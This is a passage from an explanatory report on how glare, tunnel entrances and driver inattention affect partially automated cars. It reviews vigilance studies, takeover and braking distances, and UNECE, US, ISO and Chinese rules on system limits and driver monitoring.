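*E* is the light from the glare source that reaches the eye, in lux, and *θ* is the angle in degrees between the source and the point where the driver is looking. Suppose a low sun sends 20,000 lux to the eye from 10 degrees above the road ahead. The veil is then 2,000 cd/m². Without the veil, a pedestrian in dark clothes with a luminance of 100 cd/m² has a contrast of 80% against a road with a luminance of 500 cd/m². The veil reduces this to 16%. If the sun sinks to 5 degrees and still sends 20,000 lux to the eye, the veil increases to 8,000 cd/m² and the contrast falls to about 5%.

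Light scatter in the eye increases with age and is roughly twice as strong at 70 as in a young adult. A windscreen adds more scatter, particularly if it is dirty or scratched. A sun visor removes most of the scattered light if it covers the sun without covering the road, which becomes impossible when the sun is almost on the horizon.

It is harder to establish how many crashes this causes. One approach is to compare the weather at the hour of each crash with the weather at the same hour one week earlier and one week later. This controls for the time of day, the day of the week and, largely, the season.

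Even if such a comparison found more crashes in bright sunshine, glare from a low sun would be only one possible explanation. Bright light might also make drivers misjudge their speed, and people may drive more, or faster, in good weather. Researchers would at least have to separate the hours when the sun is low from those when it is high.

Police reports that list glare as a cause have a different weakness. An officer often has only the driver's word for it, and a driver may blame the sun rather than admit to looking at a phone. In winter the sun is also low during rush hour, when crashes are common anyway. A better study would compare traffic driving toward the sun with traffic driving away from it, on the same road at the same time. Both groups would have the same weather, and the direction facing the sun would switch between morning and evening. The difference in crashes between the two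 groups would be a much closer estimate of the effect of glare.

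## Experiments with drivers who supervise automation

Drivers who steer and control their own speed have a constant reason to look at the road. Level 2 automation removes much of that reason but still relies on the driver to notice a faded line or a stopped car. In experiments, people supervising automation usually look away more and often respond more slowly when something goes wrong. But some careful studies, including one with 71 drivers on American interstates, found no loss of alertness.

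### Why a reliable system is hard to watch

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like dial for rare double jumps of its hand. They missed more jumps as time went on, a decline psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. According to *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes of a task, and performance then levels off.

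A good Level 2 system gives the driver even less to respond to than Mackworth's dial. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of one partially automated car whose drivers had to intervene only once every 150 to 250 miles, or about every two to three and a half hours at 70 mph.

With so little to do, drivers can become less alert, which researchers call underload. Over a longer period, they may also develop passive fatigue, tiredness caused by inactivity. Their trust in the system also grows with every uneventful trip, although a driver's own experience is weak evidence of reliability. A system that fails on average in one tunnel passage out of 100 has a 13% chance of completing 200 passages without a failure, so a commuter could drive through the same tunnel for months and reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the car can handle it.

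In interviews with 103 users of Tesla's FSD Beta, *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* found that drivers became complacent over time when using Autopilot. Some described hanging weights on the steering wheel or falling asleep. The risk seemed highest on simple highways, where the system works best. Interviews can't show how common this is, and people who volunteer to test unfinished software may not be typical owners.

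### Too little stimulation or depleted attention

Researchers disagree about why vigilance declines. According to the underload account, people give less attention to an undemanding task, either because their capacity shrinks to fit it or because they make less effort. According to the depletion account, watching for rare events is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than they recover.

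| | Underload | Depletion |
|---|---|---|
| When attention falls | Within minutes of the demand falling | Gradually, with time on the task |
| How the task feels | Easy or boring | Tiring and demanding |
| Effect of a small extra task | May restore attention | Should speed up the decline |
| Likely remedy | Something useful to do | A break |

A third explanation is mind-wandering, when attention shifts from the road to the driver's own thoughts. McWilliams and Ward found that 11 of the 20 driving studies they reviewed named passive fatigue, mind-wandering or both as possible causes. The two are hard to tell apart because both can produce slow responses and more blinking. Heart rate may help distinguish them. It tends to rise during mind-wandering in other tasks but fell in some of the automation studies, which favours passive fatigue, though more than one process could affect the same driver.

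### A weaker brain response within minutes

*Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher, 2017) tested the underload account with drives too short to cause much fatigue. Twenty people drove a simulator six times for about five minutes each, three times manually and three times with automation, at different speeds. None of them had used automation before, and the researchers told them it was not fully reliable and that they should always monitor it.

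Meanwhile, the drivers heard a tone every second and pressed a button whenever it was high, which happened a fifth of the time. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's response. The researchers were most interested in the P3, a peak in voltage roughly 250 to 400 milliseconds after a sound, which tends to be larger when a person gives the sound more attention.

The P3 was smaller under automation, and drivers rated the automated drives as less demanding. The N1, an earlier peak linked to perceiving the sound, did not change. This suggests that the drivers heard the tones equally well but gave less attention to interpreting them, as the underload account predicts.

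The experiment also gave the depletion account some support. Over the session, the P3 shrank and drivers reported feeling sleepier, whichever mode they were using. However, they did not rate the later drives as more demanding, although the depletion account predicts that they would.

The smaller P3 had no visible effect on how the drivers responded to the tones. They were correct at least 98% of the time in every condition and typically responded in about 0.37 seconds. The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference, or the drivers may have had enough attention left for it. Solís-Marcos and colleagues did not test whether drivers with a smaller P3 also took over control more slowly.

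### An hour on a dark road

Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025) used much longer drives in *Mind the road*. Twenty-eight people drove a simulator at night at 80 km/h, for an hour manually and an hour with automation, and could see only 80 to 100 metres ahead. Every four to six seconds they passed a white car parked at the roadside, and they had to press a button if it stuck out into the lane, as about one in seven did.

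The drivers seemed much sleepier under automation. A standard measure of eye closure was two to three times as high as in manual driving throughout the hour. Alpha waves, a brain rhythm that tends to strengthen when attention to the outside world weakens, had about 55% more power in recordings from a full electrode cap. Both measures also rose over time, in automated and manual driving alike.

Yet drivers judged the parked cars correctly about 99% of the time in either mode. Reaction times did not differ reliably between the modes, although they lengthened slightly over the hour under automation. These results are a good reason not to treat signs of sleepiness as proof that a driver would miss a hazard.

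The experiment is also a fairly easy test of vigilance, because a badly parked car appeared about every 37 seconds and stayed in view for 3.5 seconds. A real driver on a motorway who had to intervene once every 150 to 250 miles would wait at least 200 times as long between interventions.

Greenlee and colleagues obtained a clearer decline with a harder version of this task. In one of their experiments, drivers saw each car for only a fifth of a second. In another, which lasted 40 minutes, drivers in both modes detected fewer hazards as time went on. Fewer detections can mean that people see less well or that they have become more reluctant to press the button, so the researchers also calculated sensitivity:

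*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve. A driver who reports 90% of the hazards and wrongly reports 10% of the harmless cars has a *d*′ of about 2.6. If the rates change to 80% and 4%, *d*′ is still about 2.6, so the driver has only become less willing to report a hazard. If they change to 80% and 20%, *d*′ falls to 1.7, so the driver has become worse at telling hazards from harmless cars. Scanlon and colleagues report that sensitivity fell only in Greenlee's automated condition, where false alarms also became more frequent.

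### Where drivers look

Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, studied what drivers take in when they look away. Twenty-seven people drove a straight simulated highway for ten minutes in each mode, passing ten billboards with familiar logos, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Afterwards, they took a surprise test on which logos they had seen.

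| | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the road and mirrors | 65% | 42% |
| Billboards looked at, out of 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Total time looking at billboards | 3.2 s | 6.3 s |
| Logos recognised, out of 10 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

Drivers also remembered a larger share of the billboards they had looked at, about 70% compared with 51%, so they were not just staring blankly. Jalal Eddine and colleagues suggest that this deeper interest in the roadside could make drivers slower to return their attention to the road when they need to.

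The billboards explain very little of the drop from 65% to 42%, because drivers spent only three extra seconds looking at them. Drivers must have spent most of the remaining time on other things. Nothing in the experiment required a takeover, and drivers had little reason to keep looking ahead on a straight road with traffic only in the opposite lane.

Road studies suggest a smaller but similar change. In a study of Tesla drivers by Morando and colleagues (2021), cited by Jalal Eddine and colleagues, drivers looked at the road 76% of the time in manual driving and 64% with Autopilot. Two papers co-written by Biondi give conflicting accounts of another road study, by Gaspar and Carney (2019). Jalal Eddine and colleagues say it found that drivers spent more time looking away under automation, whereas Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual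 Behavior and Engagement*, say it found no increase in the total time spent looking away.

Vasta and Biondi combined 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things, such as use a phone, when automation was on. Their mental workload did not differ significantly whether automation was on or off. This weakens the simplest form of the underload account, in which automation always makes driving feel easier, though an average difference near zero can hide real differences between studies.

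### Real roads and first-time users

The strongest evidence against an early loss of alertness comes from Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*. In their study, 71 people who had never used partial automation drove a Cadillac, a Nissan, a Tesla and a Volvo on two interstates in Utah, with and without automation, in sessions of about 20 minutes. Every three to five seconds, a small motor on the driver's arm buzzed, and the driver pressed a switch as fast as possible.

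Heart rate, heart rate variability and reaction time did not differ significantly between driving with and without automation, for younger or older drivers. A statistical comparison favoured the model with no effect of automation by more than 100 to 1, which is much stronger evidence of no effect than a small study's failure to find a difference.

The result applies to people new to the technology, and Lohani and colleagues say that experienced users may respond differently. The participants had also just been trained, a researcher sat beside them, and the buzzing itself may have kept them alert. McWilliams and Ward describe an hour-long highway study in which 22 drivers responded more slowly to a similar buzzer under automation, and most slowly in the second half. The longer drive may explain why the results differ.

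A slow response to a buzzer is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the driver is drowsy or too busy watching the road to respond. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2020), who include much of the same Utah team, chose the second explanation in *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation*, a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. According to the foundation's summary, drivers using automation missed more buzzes and responded more slowly, but their alpha waves were weaker, which suggests that they were paying more attention to the road. By contrast, Scanlon and colleagues found stronger alpha waves under automation in their simulator.

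Fear may explain the contrast. The Utah drivers found automation more exciting than manual driving but also more nerve-racking, and a mistake at motorway speed could have killed them. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety also notes that they were not allowed to use their phones. An owner who has commuted with the automation a hundred times is not afraid of it and, in practice, can use a phone.

In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, a survey of Level 2 users, respondents said that they monitored the car most of the time. But *Reliable but multi-dimensional cognitive demand in operating partially automated vehicles* warns that drivers can misjudge their own mental state. When researchers in that study repeated their measurements on real highways, alpha waves were very consistent and reaction times to a buzzer were only moderately consistent. Measuring experienced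 owners' alpha waves over long drives would therefore be a better test than asking them.

Simulator results are probably a good guide to the direction of an effect, since drivers looked away more both in simulators and on roads. They are a poorer guide to its size, because people in simulators have no reason to fear a crash. Of the 20 studies in McWilliams and Ward's review, 18 used simulators. Nine tested each driver's response to only one emergency, because people become alert again when emergencies are frequent, but one response per person makes it hard to measure a decline over time.

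### Touching the wheel and understanding the road

When drivers take over from automation, they can have their hands on the wheel well before they know what is around them. *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving*, a 2016 study by the German insurers' accident researchers, timed each step. Drivers in a simulator were absorbed in another task when the car signalled them to take over. After 3 to 4 seconds, 90% of them had looked at the road. It took 6 to 7 seconds for 90% to have their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals, 7 to 8 seconds to switch off the automation, and 12 to 15 seconds to check the mirror and the speed display.

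A driver who has taken the wheel after seven seconds may therefore not know whether the next lane is free. These drivers were doing something that drivers are not allowed to do at Level 2, so an attentive supervisor should be faster. But their car alerted them to take over, and a Level 2 car may not.

Attentive supervisors can still respond late. McWilliams and Ward describe a simulator experiment in which a parked van suddenly pulled out. Drivers took longer to avoid it when they had been supervising automation than when they had been driving. In another experiment, drivers responded faster when the car automated only steering or only speed than when it automated both. A study with 30 people and two emergencies per drive found no significant difference between automated and manual driving, but it may have been too small to detect one.

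*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports a test-track experiment in which 76 people supervised a system that drove faultlessly for half an hour. The car in front then changed lanes and revealed a dummy car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the object while looking straight at it, although they had received instructions about the system's limits and reminders had kept their eyes on the road. Most of them had apparently expected the car to brake or steer by itself, and realised too late that it would not.

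In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), a further analysis of 76 drivers, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues found that only those who highly trusted the automation crashed. Some never put their hands on the wheel. These drivers saw the object clearly. Glare or fog would have given them less time to see it, but might have made them doubt the system sooner.

Researchers have tested takeovers in bad weather mostly in simulators. In *Investigation of older driver's takeover performance in highly automated vehicles in adverse weather conditions*, Li, Blythe and colleagues (2018) tested 76 drivers in clear weather, rain, snow and fog. Drivers took over more slowly and controlled the car less well in bad weather, especially in snow and fog. Takeovers in low sun or at tunnel exits are much harder to test in a simulator because the screens are too dim to dazzle drivers.

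### How early a warning must come

Suppose that a car at 70 mph (31.3 metres per second) approaches a stopped car, and only the driver will brake. The distance needed is

*d* = *v* · *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

where *v* is the speed, *t* the time from the warning until the brakes take effect and *a* the deceleration. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car covers 47 metres before braking and 70 metres while stopping. The warning must therefore come 117 metres before the stopped car, or 3.7 seconds away at the original speed.

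Both values are assumptions, and 1.5 seconds is optimistic. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* (Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people who expected the car in front to brake took about 2 seconds on average to respond to its brake lights. The table shows how the required distance grows with a slower response.

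| Time before braking | Distance before braking | Total distance | Travel time at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 47 m | 117 m | 3.7 s |
| 2 s | 63 m | 133 m | 4.2 s |
| 4 s | 125 m | 195 m | 6.2 s |
| 7 s | 219 m | 289 m | 9.2 s |

The car also needs time to recognise the problem before it can warn the driver. If that takes 2 seconds, it adds 63 metres to every row. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, stopping takes 122 metres instead of 70.

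Dipped headlights reach about 60 metres, roughly half the distance in the best case. With the same reaction and braking, the car could stop within 60 metres only at 73 km/h (45 mph) or slower. Slowing down early when visibility is poor therefore helps even if the driver's attention stays the same.

Steering errors can leave less time. If a car has 75 centimetres to spare on each side and drifts at half a metre per second, it reaches the line after 1.5 seconds. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond would start correcting just as the car crossed the line. If the automation fails without warning, the driver must also notice the drift before responding.

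### Warnings that help, and what they cost

Pi-Ruano and colleagues tested whether speech could give drivers more time. Thirty-nine people used a simulator that controlled their speed while they steered (Level 1). They had to take over when an electronic road sign announced roadworks in their lane. On one of two drives, they also heard the message inside the car.

Drivers responded an average of 158 metres before the sign when they heard the spoken message, compared with 67 metres when they had to read it. At 110 km/h, the difference is about 3 seconds. Much of it is due to the experiment's design, because the speech began 250 metres before the sign, when nobody could read it yet. But speech has the same practical advantage in fog or at a tunnel mouth, where it can warn drivers before they can see the hazard.

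The researchers had also hoped that speech would make drivers more alert in general, but drivers did not respond faster to the car in front on the drive with spoken messages. The group that heard the messages on their first drive responded faster on both drives, at 1.8 seconds compared with 2.15, although the two groups had already differed in their tendency to mind-wander.

A continuous display of the system's confidence could prepare drivers without an alarm. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues tested one with 59 drivers in simulated snow (*Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*, 2013). Drivers who saw the display took over faster when they had to, but they also spent more time looking away from the road.

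That may be a sensible trade if the display is accurate. In the Florida recordings, however, a second camera had trouble with the line in some stretches, and in half of those the cars' displayed lane status never changed to "not detected". A driver who relies on such a display to decide when to look up would be worse off than one without a display.

Staged alerts start with a quiet message and add sound, vibration or braking if the driver doesn't respond. In 2024, IIHS reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month and received nearly 4,000 attention reminders. After the first week, the share of reminders that escalated fell by almost two thirds. The drivers learned to respond sooner, but it is less clear whether they paid more attention, because they could stop the reminder by nudging the wheel.

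Sound matters in such alerts because drivers may overlook a symbol. In *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, a driver in a Tesla Model X believed that Autopilot was on when it was off. The paper cites earlier work that attributes such confusion partly to the lack of noticeable sound warnings. Tesla later removed the chime from its alert for degraded vision, which may make that alert easier to miss.

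Stricter checks on the driver also have limits. Torque sensors in the steering wheel can register a weight as a hand. In Pipkorn and colleagues' analysis, requiring hands on the wheel made no difference to how drivers responded. Eye-tracking cameras are harder to fool and can detect a driver looking at a phone, but they would not have identified the 21 drivers who crashed with their eyes on the obstacle. McWilliams and Ward point out that eye trackers are sensitive to changes in light, so they may work worst at a tunnel exit or in low sun.

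Brain recordings might detect fatigue earlier than eye closure does. In Scanlon and colleagues' experiment, alpha waves measured with a full cap of electrodes had risen significantly by the second ten minutes, and eye closure by the third. The team also tested a small grid of electrodes around the ear, which would be more practical in a car, but had to discard one of its channels for six of 27 drivers. Since drivers with stronger alpha waves still detected nearly every hazard, a warning based on these waves might often be unnecessary.

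False alarms make people less likely to respond to real ones. In the laboratory study *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that about 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If drivers did the same with a detector that catches 95% of degraded road segments but gives true alarms only 16% of the time, they would respond in about 15 of every 100 degraded segments. If the car used a map and the sun's position to raise the share of true alarms to 89%, they would respond in about 85. Drivers may be more willing to check than the laboratory participants were, since looking up takes little effort, but braking for a false alarm on a busy motorway can cause a crash.

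## What regulations and owner's manuals require at the system's limits

Regulations set minimum requirements for when a car warns its driver and what it does if nobody responds. Owner's manuals list conditions in which the carmaker doesn't expect the system to work well. These sources show what authorities demand and what carmakers promise, but a car can pass every test in a regulation and still stop detecting the lane line in low sun.

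### Limits that a Level 2 car must detect

The main international rule for partial automation is *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), in force since 22 September 2024. UNECE vehicle regulations apply in the European Union and many other countries, but not in the United States.

The regulation uses "system boundaries" to mean the limits within which the manufacturer has designed the system to assist the driver, together with any conditions that impair it. The manufacturer lists these boundaries for each car and must at least consider the example conditions in an annex.

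While the system is on, it "shall aim to detect" these boundaries. UNECE uses "shall" for what a car must always do and "shall aim to" for results that outside disturbances may sometimes prevent, so a car that fails to detect one patch of glare has not necessarily broken the rule.

If the car detects that it is approaching a boundary, it must inform the driver "with appropriate lead time", but the regulation doesn't specify how many seconds. If it detects that it has crossed one, it must notify the driver immediately, go into stand-by and end its assistance in a way that the driver can control. If the car can't detect a boundary, the manufacturer must convince the approval authority that this inability doesn't make the system unsafe.

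How this applies at a tunnel entrance depends on the manufacturer's list. If the list includes sudden changes of light, a car with a suitable map could notify the driver several hundred metres before the tunnel. A car that relies only on its camera image can't notify the driver until the image deteriorates, which may be at the tunnel mouth. If the car can't detect the problem at all, the driver gets no notice.

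For a worn line on a sunny day, a manufacturer could reasonably argue that this last case is safe because the driver is watching the road. The argument is much weaker at a tunnel entrance, where the driver's eyes may still be adapted to sunlight.

The regulation also lets manufacturers use messages the driver can see, hear or feel, alone or in a suitable combination. It requires a second signal in certain situations, such as when the system has reached its limits, the driver isn't steering and a front tyre starts to cross a lane marking. By then the driver has little time to correct the drift. A silent message about poor camera vision, like the one NHTSA is questioning in the Tesla investigation, might satisfy the general rule if the authority considered it timely and clear.

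### How long a driver can look away

UNECE's rules are more precise about keeping the driver engaged. Above 10 km/h, the car must respond within set time limits when the driver looks away from the areas that matter for driving, which don't include the dashboard. The table shows the cumulative time limits and how far a car travels in those times at 100 km/h.

| Response to a driver who keeps looking away | Latest time | Distance covered |
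|---|---|---|
| Request to look at the road | 5 s | 139 m |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 222 m |
| Alert to take control immediately | 13 s | 361 m |
| Car begins to bring itself to a stop | 18 s | 500 m |

A driver who looked down at a phone when entering the one-kilometre tunnel could therefore be halfway through before the car began to stop. These are maximum times, and a manufacturer may shorten them or skip stages.

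The limits for hands are longer. The car must prompt the driver to hold the wheel after 5 seconds with hands off, or after 10 if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. It must strengthen the prompt within another 10 seconds and begin stopping within 10 more. The total is 25 to 30 seconds, or 694 to 833 metres at 100 km/h.

A glance back at the road can count as renewed attention if it lasts long enough for the situation, and at least 0.2 seconds. The car travels less than 6 metres in that time. To prevent drivers from exploiting this, manufacturers must have a strategy for repeated short glances away, such as requiring a longer look at the road.

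According to the regulation's introduction, driver monitoring can't directly assess cognitive disengagement. The monitoring camera can also fail when the light changes. The regulation doesn't allow the system to start unless it can monitor the driver. But if the system temporarily loses track of the driver's gaze while driving, the regulation only forbids it from leaving its lane, so it can keep steering through a tunnel.

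These details may change. The regulation now has two versions, the original text and the newer 01 series of amendments. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists a March 2026 draft that would change the newer version's requirements on system boundaries, visual engagement and when a car can withhold hands-on requests on "highway-like" roads. It also reports that a working group proposed changes to the original text's boundary and monitoring rules in April.

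### Ten seconds to take over at Level 3

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a form of conditional automation (Level 3). It came into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. The current series of amendments, in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, dates from 4 January 2023. These amendments raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions for lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022).

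When the car reaches its limits, it must issue a "transition demand", the regulation's term for a takeover request. UNECE explains that the car must at the same moment shut off any non-driving activity the driver is doing on its built-in screens. The car must intensify the request within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally at least 10 seconds after the request began. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, generally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

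A car that stays at 100 km/h for those 10 seconds covers 278 metres and then needs another 96 to stop, or 374 metres in total. At 130 km/h the total is 524 metres.

The regulation treats planned and unplanned events differently. If the manufacturer has excluded tunnels from the design domain and the map shows one ahead, the car must issue a takeover request early enough to stop before the tunnel if the driver doesn't respond. At 100 km/h, that means at least 374 metres before the entrance. If the car instead detects at the entrance that its sensors are working poorly, and the driver doesn't respond to the request, it stops 374 metres inside the tunnel.

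Ten seconds should be enough for most drivers to take the wheel. But some distracted drivers in the German insurers' experiment took longer than that to check the mirror, so they would be steering inside the tunnel before they knew what was behind them.

Regulation 157 also requires strategies for conditions that shorten the sensors' range. Its examples include preventing the driver from switching the system on, returning control to the driver and reducing speed. Regulation 171 requires a Level 2 car to respond to its limits, but leaves more of the noticing to the driver.

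### How standards describe tunnels and light

Both regulations rely on manufacturers to describe their systems' limits. ISO 34503 (*Road Vehicles*, 2023), the international standard for describing a design domain, provides a common vocabulary for this. It is intended mainly for Levels 3 and 4, and includes illumination among the conditions that change during a drive.

The standard's table of contents lists separate clauses for special structures and for illumination (ISO, 2023). Its British forerunner, PAS 1883:2020, included tunnels, bridges and toll plazas among the special structures. Under illumination, it included day, night, artificial light and the position of the sun. The standards body BSI has since turned the British document into a guide to the international one (BSI, *Operational design domain*, 2025).

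This means a designer can allow both tunnels and bright sunshine without considering the change from one to the other. ISO 34503 provides for inclusions, exclusions and conditional statements, so a manufacturer could write a more careful rule. For example, the rule could allow tunnels except when the sun is less than 10 degrees above the horizon and the road leaves the tunnel towards it. The car could check this with a map and a clock. But the standard only helps to express the limit, and the manufacturer still has to find it by testing.

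### Emergency braking in the dark

In May 2024, NHTSA adopted FMVSS 127, a US standard for automatic emergency braking. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, by the law firm Nelson Mullins, new cars and light trucks must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

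Most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply with FMVSS 127, the US automatic emergency braking standard for light vehicles. In early 2025, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025) delayed the effective date of some amendments, which is separate from the compliance date. The compliance date may already have changed, or could still change. A picture uploaded in November 2026 to accompany The BRAKE Report's *Automatic Emergency Braking Rule Delayed* has a label about a delay to FMVSS 127.

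The rule requires cars to brake automatically for pedestrians at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 35 metres to stop from that speed, well within the reach of dipped beams. However, one of the SUVs in the crosswalk tests didn't slow at all from a much lower speed. The rule addresses darkness, but drivers can't infer from it that a car will brake for someone standing in front of a low sun.

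China has also made emergency braking rules mandatory. Its new standard for light vehicles takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to SESEC's *First Mandatory Standard for Automotive Driver Assistance Systems in China*.

### Night and fog tests in China

China's first mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* reports that about 70% of new passenger cars in China have Level 2 systems. The standard combines track tests, road trials and a review of the manufacturer's documents. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) announced the standard on 2 July 2026 (Li, 2026, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*). AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and 4 autonomous*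 reports that a separate standard for Levels 3 and 4 follows on 1 July 2027.

MIIT's 2025 consultation draft, *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* ("Safety requirements of combined driver assistance system"), proposes detailed tests, though the numbers in the adopted version may differ. The draft requires manufacturers to describe how each system handles tunnels, time of day and weather, and to list any limits the system can't detect.

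Systems that can follow a navigation route faced the hardest tests. On motorways and similar roads, a car had to cope with:

- an overturned car lying across its lane
- a car cutting in front of it
- a car ahead changing lanes to reveal a stationary one
- lane closures at roadworks
- a brown cardboard box, 50 centimetres on each side

If the system could operate at night, testers had to repeat all five tests with no more than 1 lux of background light, using dipped beams if the system allowed a choice. The overturned car and the box are useful tests because neither looks like ordinary traffic.

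The draft required only one run of each test. A car that succeeds in 90% of attempts has a 59% chance of passing all five night tests, so a pass is weak evidence of high reliability.

Four other track tests check whether the system responds to its limits on speed, day or night driving, rain and fog. In the fog test, a car whose manufacturer doesn't claim it can handle fog drives into a foggy stretch at least 200 metres long, with visibility of about 350 metres. Testers note whether the car tells the driver to take control before it leaves the fog. This tests degradation detection directly, and few other rules describe such a test so concretely.

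None of the four tests reproduces a tunnel entrance. The draft defined daytime as at least 2,000 lux and night as no more than 1 lux. Gamache and colleagues measured about 30 lux inside a road tunnel, which would count as neither. The tests also covered each kind of light separately, without a sudden change between them. However, the draft exempted measuring equipment from its accuracy requirements inside tunnels, which suggests that MIIT expected some road trials to include them.

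### What manuals leave to the driver

Owner's manuals often describe the problem quite precisely. For years, Honda's manuals have warned that its lane keeping can be affected by sudden changes of light at tunnel entrances and exits, low sun, darkness, and faded or duplicate lane markings. Toyota's contain similar warnings about tunnels, dim surroundings, strong light shining into the camera and unclear lines. Tesla's warn that bright light, poor visibility and badly worn markings can interfere with its automatic steering. The wording differs between models and years, so owners need the manual for their own car and software version.

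A manual's list of conditions in which the system may fail shows that the manufacturer knows about these weaknesses, but not how often the system fails. Manuals typically list rare and common faults in the same way, and manufacturers have a legal reason to include every condition they can think of. A driver who took a warning about low sun, shadows, tunnels, rain and darkness literally would have to switch the system off for much of an ordinary commute, and few would do so each time.

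Some limits work even if the driver has never read the manual, because the system enforces them. A system that its maker has restricted to daylight can be designed not to start after dark. Under UN Regulation 171, a Level 2 system can't activate if the driver's seat belt is unfastened or it has detected that it is outside its boundaries. But a manual's warning about tunnel exits works only if the driver remembers it at the right moment, recognises the situation and acts.

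Ford's rule against responding to stationary objects at high speed falls between the two. The software always applied this rule, but the driver had to know about it and brake. A software limit therefore protects people only if the car also stops doing what it can't do safely, or at least warns the driver.

UNECE requires manufacturers to provide free, understandable information about a system's capabilities and boundaries in addition to the manual, and forbids them to mislead customers about the level of automation. But it acknowledges that an approval authority can't guarantee that drivers read or understand the material. MIIT's draft went further by requiring the system to stay off until it had checked that the driver had completed training and confirmed reading the instructions.

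### What a car can do when it sees badly

When a car detects poor visibility, it can slow down, warn the driver earlier, require closer attention, keep driver assistance from being switched on, return control to the driver, or stop. Each response carries a different risk in a tunnel, and most work better if the car begins them before it enters.

Slowing down gives both the car and the driver more time. At 73 km/h, a car can stop within the range of its dipped beams. Slowing to that speed from 100 km/h at a gentle 1 metre per second squared takes 7.5 seconds and 180 metres. If the driver behind brakes the same way 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by 11 metres. That driver can see the brake lights and the reason for them on the open road, but could be surprised just inside the tunnel if their eyes haven't adapted yet.

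An earlier warning would have little effect on traffic. Ten seconds before the entrance, a car travelling at 100 km/h is 278 metres away, still in daylight, and the driver can look around properly. But drivers will probably ignore a warning that comes at every tunnel, and a text warning could draw their eyes to the screen just as the tunnel comes into view.

The car can also require more attention, for instance by making the driver keep hands on the wheel from 300 metres before a tunnel until after the exit. UN Regulation 171 permits this because the times it sets are upper limits. But a driver with hands on the wheel may still not steer, and being told to take the wheel inside the tunnel may add to the confusion.

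If the system is still off, refusing to engage is probably the safest response, since the driver is already in control. But a driver might press the button, miss the refusal and believe that the car is steering. A clear sound would help. If the system is already on, the car has to hand control back to the driver instead.

Handing control back to the driver at a tunnel entrance is risky because the driver may see no better there than the car's camera does. Mehri and colleagues calculated that a driver approaching the Iranian tunnel would barely see an obstacle at the entrance. It would be better for the car to hand over well before the tunnel, or to keep assisting for a few seconds while the driver's eyes adapt. UNECE requires Level 2 systems to avoid a sudden loss of steering support in some of these situations, but a car can only continue safely if it still has usable information, for example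 from lidar or the vehicle ahead.

Stopping is the obvious response when a driver may be asleep or ill. On an open motorway the car may be able to reach the hard shoulder, but many tunnels have only ordinary lanes. MIIT's draft allowed a car to stop in its own lane, a lane to the right, an emergency lane or a hard shoulder. A following driver at 100 km/h who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 97 metres to stop, and may have trouble seeing a stopped car from that distance if it is just inside the tunnel entrance.

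If the car can still follow the lane, driving slowly to the exit with its hazard lights on may be safer than stopping. At 50 km/h, the one-kilometre tunnel takes 72 seconds. A car approaching from behind at 100 km/h would close the gap at only 50 km/h, and if the cars were of similar weight, a collision would release about a quarter of the energy it would if the front car were stationary. But if the driver needs urgent medical care or the sensors can no longer detect the road, the car has to stop, preferably in a lay-by or at least beyond the dark stretch just inside the entrance.

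## Studies of what drivers know and what training changes

Most owners understand roughly what driver assistance does, but surveys suggest they are much less sure where it stops working. Training can improve their answers to questions about these systems and sometimes their driving. But few drivers seek it out, and researchers have rarely tested it with dark tunnel entrances or low sun.

### What owners know about the limits

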